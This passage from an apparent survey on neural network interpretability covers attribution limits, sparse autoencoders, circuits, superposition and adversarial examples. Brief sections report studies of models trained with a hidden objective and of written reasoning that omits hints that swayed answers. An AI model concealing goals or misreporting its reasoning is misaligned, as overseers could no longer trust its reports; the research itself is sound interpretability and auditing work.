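- The question concerns a limited range around the current value of an input, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.
- The network can combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
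- The user sees only the attribution and knows nothing else about the network.

Suppose the user applies a rule to the score to decide whether the network behaves in way A or way B. In the worst case over all such networks, the probability of recognising A plus the probability of recognising B is at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, so the rule is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

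Three functions of one input show the idea:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2.
- ReLU(x − 1) rises at x = 2.
- x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1.5) falls at x = 2.

All three are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so every complete method with a baseline of 0 must give x a score of 1. Nobody can tell from this score whether raising x slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it the same.

Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested 20 examples per network. To find the correct answers, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They tried to predict from the attributions whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input.

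SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input and used a sample of ten pixels, so they do not show that maps of larger regions are useless.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, a user can run the network on randomly altered inputs and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input. If it changes by at least c somewhere in a range of length r, the probability of detecting this with n trials is at least

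1 − (1 − 2c/(L·r))ⁿ

For c = 0.01, r = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials have a 92% chance of detecting the change. If ten pixels can all change at once, roughly 20,000 trials are needed for a chance above 90%, because the required number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds it unsurprising that simple scores cannot describe a very complicated function. It argues that they fail even for simple functions when there is a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead. For f = x₁·x₂, giving the pair a score of 1 would avoid the misleading score of one half for each input. But the method then has to choose the groups, and the score of a large group reveals little about the inputs in it.

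### Rankings that change after retraining

A May 2026 preprint concerns a different use of attributions, ranking inputs by their overall importance to a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts input j above input k whenever the model's own scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
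- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

The proof assumes that for any two inputs j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on j and another that relies more on k. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it must rank j above k for every model, including the one that relies more on k, so it is not faithful to that model.

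The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ are the simplest case. If training treats both inputs alike and never produces an exact tie, each input ranks first half the time. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They claim the result only for neural networks in which training makes one input in each correlated group dominant. A computer program checked the proof but cannot check whether real training meets this condition.

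The paper's formulas for the size of the problem are less reliable than the theorem. For boosted decision trees and a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that the dominant input appears in 5.3 times as many splits as the others. The measured ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

A scoring method can still have any two of the three properties. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when two inputs are equally important. This suits a scientist who wants to know which inputs such models tend to rely on. An applicant rejected by a particular model needs an explanation of that model, so stability under retraining is the property to give up.

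Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a method can be complete and linear without its scores being a reliable guide to the effect of changing an input. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe this earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

### Shortcuts that attribution exposed

Despite these limits, researchers have used attributions to find faults that accuracy scores had not revealed. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard test. Its heat maps often marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car made it classify the car as a horse.

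This classifier was not a neural network, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used a similar approach to find the shortcuts in their COVID-19 networks. In both cases the researchers used a heat map to decide where to look, then tested what it suggested with a direct experiment. A misleading map would have wasted their time, but the experiment could still have exposed the error.

Such an experiment has a correct answer because it specifies which inputs change, what values they take, and which output to measure. For example, running the network once more shows whether it still classifies the photograph as a horse when grass replaces the tag. Asking why the network chose "horse" leaves all of these choices open. The same approach leads to counterfactual explanations, which are found by searching for a nearby input that gives a different output. Heat maps remain useful for choosing what to test, because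 a photograph has too many regions and possible replacements to try them all.

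## Reading a network's internals, and building readable ones

Replacing the tag in a horse photograph with grass shows whether a classifier relied on the tag, but not how its layers turned the tag into the answer "horse". Researchers who have a network's weights can look for the steps in between, because they can compute and change any activation for any input. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and inspect all of its roughly 124 million weights, but none of them is labeled with what it means.

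Reading a network's internals would be easier if every unit stood for one thing. *Curve Detectors* describes a disagreement among researchers about whether units are meaningful at all. Some units in image classifiers respond to a single kind of pattern, while others respond to several unrelated ones. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

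### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues attribute such mixed units to the number of things a network has to represent. They define a feature, roughly, as a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or a mention of a famous person, that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with m units has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the network represents more than m features by using directions that overlap.

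Their toy model takes a list x of n features. Each feature is usually 0 (inactive) and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and Wᵀh measures how far h points along each direction. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′.

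With three equally important features and two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Features A, B and C are then arrows of length 1 pointing to 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, with coordinates (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). The overlap of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, which is −0.5 for every pair. The table shows what the model restores when b is zero and each active feature has the value 1.

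| Active features | Wᵀh for A, B and C | Restored values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers a single active feature exactly, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. Two active features weaken each other, and three cancel out. If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so errors are rare. If each is active half the time, 57% of those inputs have two or more. So when features were common, the trained toy models gave some of them separate dimensions and ignored the rest, and they used superposition only when features were rare.

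Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, where neighbouring arrows have a positive overlap of 0.31 that the ReLU does not remove. The model needs a negative bias b to suppress it. Suppose training lengthens all five arrows by 20% and sets b to −0.45. A fully active feature then produces 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 at its own position and 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 at its neighbours. The bias also removes weak signals. A feature with a value of 0.3 produces 0.43, which is less than the 0.45 that the bias subtracts.

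The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions. A real layer could therefore hold far more features than it has units, and each unit would help represent many of them. This would also explain why random combinations of units looked as meaningful as single units to Szegedy and colleagues. A layer may still leave some features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial state of the toy model in which some features overlap and others get no direction. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

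### Training a dictionary of features

If features lie along unknown, overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues describe a typical case in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They ran the language model Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and recorded the 2,304 activations that one layer produced for each token. The dictionary had 32 times as many entries, 73,728. For activations h, the autoencoder computes

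z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each value in z states how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ zⱼ

The first term makes the reconstruction ĥ accurate and the second keeps most features at zero. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the largest values. In these experiments, between 80 and 320 features were active per token.

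The features have no names at first. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the passages have in common. A second model then uses only this description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Its accuracy averaged about 90% for the trained dictionaries.

An accurate description of a feature does not prove that the network uses it, so researchers also change feature values and watch the output. In one standard test, they transfer some of the values for "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and held it at ten times its usual maximum, after which the model described itself as the bridge.

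Sparse autoencoders also work on image classifiers. Gorton (2024) trained them on the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that some units nobody had been able to interpret contribute to features with a clear meaning.

### A circuit for curves

A list of features describes a layer's activations but not how the network produces or uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as the reason for studying circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour.

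One of the best-understood circuits in an image classifier detects curves in InceptionV1. The first layer detects edges, later layers combine them into short lines, and ten curve neurons combine the lines into arcs, each in its own range of orientations. For example, a hypothetical neuron for the top of a circle could add the outputs of three line detectors, for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right, and subtract 2. A complete arc activates all three detectors and gives 3 − 2 = 1. A straight level line activates only one and gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

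*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested this account by rebuilding the circuit. One of the researchers set the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand, without looking at the originals. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the real ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for the account of the ten neurons, but that account covers only an intermediate step. It doesn't explain how later layers use the curves or why the network gives a photograph its final label.

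### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced a behaviour all the way to the output in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

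GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. To find those that matter, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with the output it has for a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell, the head had contributed to it. Working backwards from the output, they found three main groups:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repetition.
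2. Other heads pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to both occurrences of "John".
3. The last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads, or 18% of the model's heads. When Wang and colleagues let only these heads work normally and fixed the others at their average output, the model kept about 87% of its lead. They describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence.

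The 87% also depends on the rest of the network. The experiments left the layers between the attention layers untouched, and when Wang and colleagues disabled all of these in-between layers except the first, the model failed at the task. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues found that such percentages change considerably with the method used to switch components off. The circuit also contains backup heads, which start copying the name only when the usual ones are disabled, so removing a component can change the mechanism under study. The circuit failed the hardest of the original completeness tests.

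The list of heads is right, but the three-step description of what they do is too simple. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried sentences that violate the description's assumptions, for instance by repeating both names. An algorithm that removes every repeated name should fail on these sentences, but the same circuit still did the task.

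### What the dictionaries miss

A dictionary never reproduces the activations exactly. The best autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues explained about 85% of the variance. The unexplained part can matter a great deal. When OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features in 2024, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

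Even a good reconstruction can use the wrong features. In the clock example, suppose A and B are often active together. Their arrows at 12 and 4 add up to an arrow of length 1 pointing to 2. A dictionary with an entry for 2 o'clock can represent this pair with one coefficient of 1 instead of two, so the penalty on active features favours the merged entry over the two real ones.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how often autoencoders miss true features by constructing artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them common. When all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%.

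Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries for Gemma with ones whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values.

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Directions kept near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
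| Targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each direction in the near-random dictionaries could still turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to gain an overlap of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction. When the random directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for edits to about 0.6, although concept detection barely declined. Training therefore finds something, but most of these scores would look respectable even if it had found very little. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

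Practical comparisons have also been unfavourable. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that an instruction in the prompt steered a model's output better than changing dictionary features did. That year, however, Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden objective that it had trained into a language model, and the three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, partly with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only use the model, and it failed. Because the successful teams also searched the training data, it is unclear how much the dictionaries contributed.

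### Do two training runs find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched entries across each pair and counted two as the same feature if their directions overlapped by at least 0.7. Dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while smaller ones on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a single run misses features that a person would find meaningful.

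Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. Most features returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. They lay in much the same subspace in every run, but each run picked different directions within it.

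Part of the disagreement comes from scale. The 75% figure is for a dictionary of 16,384 features on a small model, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew. Frequent, influential features seem to be reproducible, but a dictionary is not the only possible list of what a network represents. If an auditor searches one dictionary for a dangerous feature and finds none, a dictionary from another training run might still contain it.

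### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem. If a network contains two copies of a detector and needs only one, either copy alone passes the test of reproducing the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that were trained on simple logical functions and small enough to check every candidate. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

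Networks with identical behaviour can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that decide, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. By a fixed criterion, the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. A circuit found in one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both have perfect test scores.

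Differences between circuits may be less serious than they look. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that structurally different circuits can implement the same computation, just as two programs can follow the same method. Results also depend on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task, but share most of these components with circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task, but vary from one example to the next.

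Researchers can avoid some of these problems by explaining one output at a time. An attribution graph traces which features influenced which others for a single prompt. Anthropic published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and found, for instance, that the model selected a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

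Superposition makes it harder to move from single prompts to general rules. In the clock example, a unit in the next layer that is meant to read feature A has a weight of 1 for A, but also −0.5 for B and C, because the arrows overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these accidental weights as a central obstacle to describing circuits that hold for all inputs.

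### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can be read as an explanation without access to the weights, but nothing in ordinary training forces it to match the computation. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. They counted only cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, so there was always an influence to omit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues planted no hints and instead looked for contradictions, such as justifying "yes" both to whether X is larger than Y and to whether Y is larger than X. They found such unfaithful reasoning in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended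 reasoning. All of these models have since been replaced, and a low rate of contradictions does not prove that the remaining reasoning is faithful. Written reasoning can reveal what influenced an answer, but the lack of any mention of an influence is poor evidence that there was none.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin concludes that for decisions with high stakes, such as bail or medical treatment, developers should stop trying to explain opaque models and build interpretable ones. The argument runs as follows:

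1. A post-hoc explanation cannot agree with the original model everywhere. If it did, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original.
2. The explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is no basis for trusting a particular decision.
3. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so this gap does not arise.
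4. For most such decisions, an interpretable model exists that is about as accurate as the opaque one.
5. Where one exists, using an opaque model adds risk without any benefit in accuracy.

The first premise applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, but an explanation can also be a narrower claim. For example, the claim "Without the tag, this photograph would not have been classified as a horse" can be exactly true without reproducing the classifier. Such claims help check a suspicion, though they leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained.

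The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Rudin supports it by observing that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are many such models, at least one is probably simple. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it does not guarantee that the search will succeed, so researchers have to test the premise on each kind of data.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

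On tables with meaningful columns, readable models usually lose little accuracy. US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial product with a 137-item questionnaire, to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached 67% accuracy with a linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants. Additive models give each column its own readable curve and add up the results. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

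Images are harder because a single pixel has no meaning that a person could follow through a formula. In 2019, Rudin and colleagues presented a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, so its reasons take the form "this beak looks like that one". On photographs of 200 bird species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. However, the network still measures how similar two parts are in a hidden layer, so a reader can't see why it matched them. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that image changes people barely notice, including compression, can alter which parts the network treats as similar.

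### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model requires the network to name intermediate concepts before it gives an answer. One part computes the concepts c from the input x, and a second part, often a simple weighted sum, computes the answer from the concepts alone:

x → c → y

Developers need training examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. Users can read the model's concepts and correct them. If the model labels a brown wing as red, a bird expert can correct the label and see the new answer.

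Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the modern version in 2020, tested it on the same 200 bird species with 112 concepts. An ordinary network was 82.5% accurate. The bottleneck model was 80.1% accurate when its two parts were trained together and 76.0% when they were trained separately. The bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network at grading arthritis on knee X-rays.

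Training both parts together makes it easier for the concepts to carry information not described by their names. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the network gives "red wing" a probability of 0.91 for the first and 0.97 for the second. Both values round to "yes", but if the second part computes 100 · (p − 0.94), it gets −3 for the first species and +3 for the second, and can tell them apart by a difference unrelated to redness. If an expert corrects both values to 1, both birds get a score of 6 and the second part can no longer use this concept to tell them apart.

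This is called leakage, and in 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that it can happen even when the two parts train separately. Replacing the probabilities with a plain yes or no prevents this kind of leakage but often lowers accuracy. Some of the 4-point advantage of joint training in the bird experiment may therefore come from leakage, in which case the more accurate model's concepts are a less reliable explanation of its predictions.

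### Language models with built-in concepts

For a long time, no readable model could compete on text. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models were largely linear or additive, which made them too limited for complex language tasks. The most ambitious attempt to change this is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model has eight billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before the output.

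The team first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label text with them. During training, the model had to predict these labels as well as the text itself. The score ℓ of a possible next token y is then an exact sum:

ℓ(y) = Σ contribution of each concept + remainder

Suppose "penalty" has a score of 6, of which 3.5 comes from "football", 1 from "criminal law" and 1.5 from a remainder that the concepts do not cover. Removing "football" lowers the score by exactly 3.5. The remainder is visible in the model's output.

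Steerling-8B was trained to generate text by filling in hidden words, so hiding a word to measure its importance produces the kind of input the model was trained on. The model can also retrieve training passages that are similar to an output in its internal representation, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these passages caused the output.

Steerling-8B's developer reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Since both the design and the computing power differ, this comparison cannot show how much the readable design itself reduces performance. The developer's series of smaller models, trained with and without the concept layer, is a better test. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer caused a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale,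 and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. These are the developer's own measurements on models far smaller than the leading ones, and they need independent confirmation.

Madsen and colleagues claim only to answer particular questions about an output, not to make the whole model understandable. The sum explains the last step, from concepts to words, but an ordinary opaque network still computes the concepts from the text. Because the library is fixed before training, two runs share the same list of concepts, unlike two sparse autoencoders. But fixing a concept's name does not guarantee its meaning. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, a variable labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender, and the sum would still add up exactly.

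## How fragility and inscrutability are connected

A network is hard to interpret when one direction in its activation space carries several kinds of information. The same overlap may also make the network easy to attack. If so, fragility and inscrutability share a cause, and removing the overlap would reduce both.

### How overlapping features could help an attacker

The directions of features in superposition overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that the network reads for feature j as

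vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ · (vᵢ·vⱼ)

Here h is the layer's list of activations, aᵢ is how active feature i is, and vᵢ·vⱼ is the overlap between two directions of length 1. The sum is interference from the other features.

Suppose 100 other features each overlap the target feature by 0.05. On an ordinary input, only a few features are active. If two are fully active, they add 0.1 to the target's reading, which a small negative bias can cancel. An attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, enough to overwhelm the bias. If the changes had random signs instead, their total effect would typically be about 0.05 in size.

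Small effects add up across features here, just as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels. How much the overlaps help the attacker depends on the norm used to limit the change. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, changing the target directly moves it by 0.1, and the overlaps raise the total to 0.6. If the limit is on the ℓ2 length of the whole change, the same overlaps increase the largest possible effect by only 12%.

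### Varying superposition in toy models

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, tested this idea on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active in between 10% and 100% of the inputs, since rarer features lead to more superposition. They attacked each model with changes to its inputs a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

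Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis also trained models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs at each level of rarity. This training made the models less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. But the robust models often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

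*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a model drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into its dimensions. The experiment also used 100 features and 20 dimensions. Thirty features had values of up to 6, and the other 70, designed to be non-robust, had values of up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of these levels, so small values alone do not explain the result.

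However, the experiment's design made this outcome likely. By the paper's formula, the attacker's ℓ2 budget was roughly 0.9 to 1.4, several times the largest value of a faint feature, so an attack could overwrite several of them. The model's task was to restore the input, so dropping faint features also added little to its error. The task had no labels, so the experiment does not show that adversarial training drops exactly the patterns that are predictive but easy to reverse.

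Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which each class has its own inputs and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. They could therefore recompute the correct label after every attack and check whether the network was wrong. When the network had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. With only two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

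The overlaps also predicted the attacks. To move an input from class s to class t most efficiently, an attacker should change each input value in proportion to the overlap between that value's direction and wₜ − wₛ, where wₛ and wₜ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The changes found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction.

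This suggests one reason attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that networks learn the same patterns from the data, since here the data determine the arrangement.

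### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in, assuming that more densely packed features are harder to reconstruct. They compared ResNet18 networks that had been trained on ImageNet to resist ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active dictionary features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

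This is weaker evidence than the toy models provide. Activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap less. Another reason for caution is that Korznikov and colleagues' near-random dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis's description of the experiment also contains an error, since it lists layer widths of up to 2,048 and the last layer of a ResNet-18 has a width of 512. Finally, they changed robustness and looked for an effect on superposition, but had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed too.

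Stevinson and colleagues came closer to that test by placing a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. The table shows their results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last column gives the correlation between the attack's effect on the other classes' scores and the effect predicted from the overlaps.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with prediction |
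|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

In a narrow layer, the overlaps between classes largely determine the form of an attack. But giving every class its own dimension hardly made the network more robust, and accuracy under attack fell from 20% to 15% of clean accuracy. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, or the attacks may exploit something else, such as non-robust features in the data. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and that an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

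### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

The connection is easier to see in heat maps of the input gradient. For an ordinary image classifier, these look like noise to a person. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) reported that the gradients of adversarially trained networks instead follow visible features such as edges. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton also found recognisable gradients under randomised smoothing, so adversarial training is not the only way to produce them.

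The attacker's formula explains part of this. The best small ℓ∞ change, ε · sign(g), raises the loss by roughly

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Adversarial training therefore works much like ordinary training with this sum added as a penalty. Penalties on absolute values tend to push small entries to zero, which leaves a map with few bright pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sparse maps to such a penalty.

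A sparse map could still mark meaningless pixels. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains why the pixels that remain tend to fall on recognisable shapes. Real images vary in only some directions. A network must react to changes along some of these to be accurate, but reacting to changes perpendicular to them doesn't improve its accuracy. Ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to remove these unneeded reactions, as Melamed and colleagues showed for unused directions, whereas robust training penalises them.

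Suppose the part of the gradient along real image directions has length 3 and the perpendicular part has length 4. The perpendicular part then makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length. If robust training shrinks it to 1, its share falls to 10%. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, perpendicular noise causes the same share of the average squared change in output. Ignoring unnatural changes and having natural-looking gradients are therefore the same property.

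Recognisable gradients are nevertheless a poor measure of robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found them even in networks trained against perturbations too small to make the networks highly robust. Srinivas and colleagues cite *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) as showing that training a network to have such gradients can make it more robust.

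### A recognisable map may not be a faithful one

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims that robust networks resemble human vision rest mostly on visualisations. Visualisations can mislead. For example, guided backpropagation produced convincing outlines even for networks with random weights.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured both human trust and faithfulness. They showed 65 graduate students gradient maps for 20 images from CIFAR-10 and FMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The students' average agreement with "I trust the model's classification", on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

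Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how much the network's performance fell. For the type of map that the students saw, adversarial training changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on FMNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. The score for integrated gradients improved more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on a small subset of ImageNet, but it did not improve on FMNIST. Adversarial training may therefore make some maps more faithful, but the large rise in trust is not evidence that it does.

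A noisy map can also be correct, because an ordinary network may really react to scattered pixels. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) shows a similar problem in images made of blocks, only one of which contains the evidence for the label. An ordinary network's gradient also marked an uninformative block, because that position held the evidence in other training images. Such a map is a good guide to where a change would affect the output, even though it is misleading about where the evidence is in this image. Robust networks' gradients mostly don't mark these uninformative blocks, which suggests that robust training improves maps by making the network's behaviour simpler.

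### Explanations that change while the answer stays the same

An attacker can also aim at the explanation. Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

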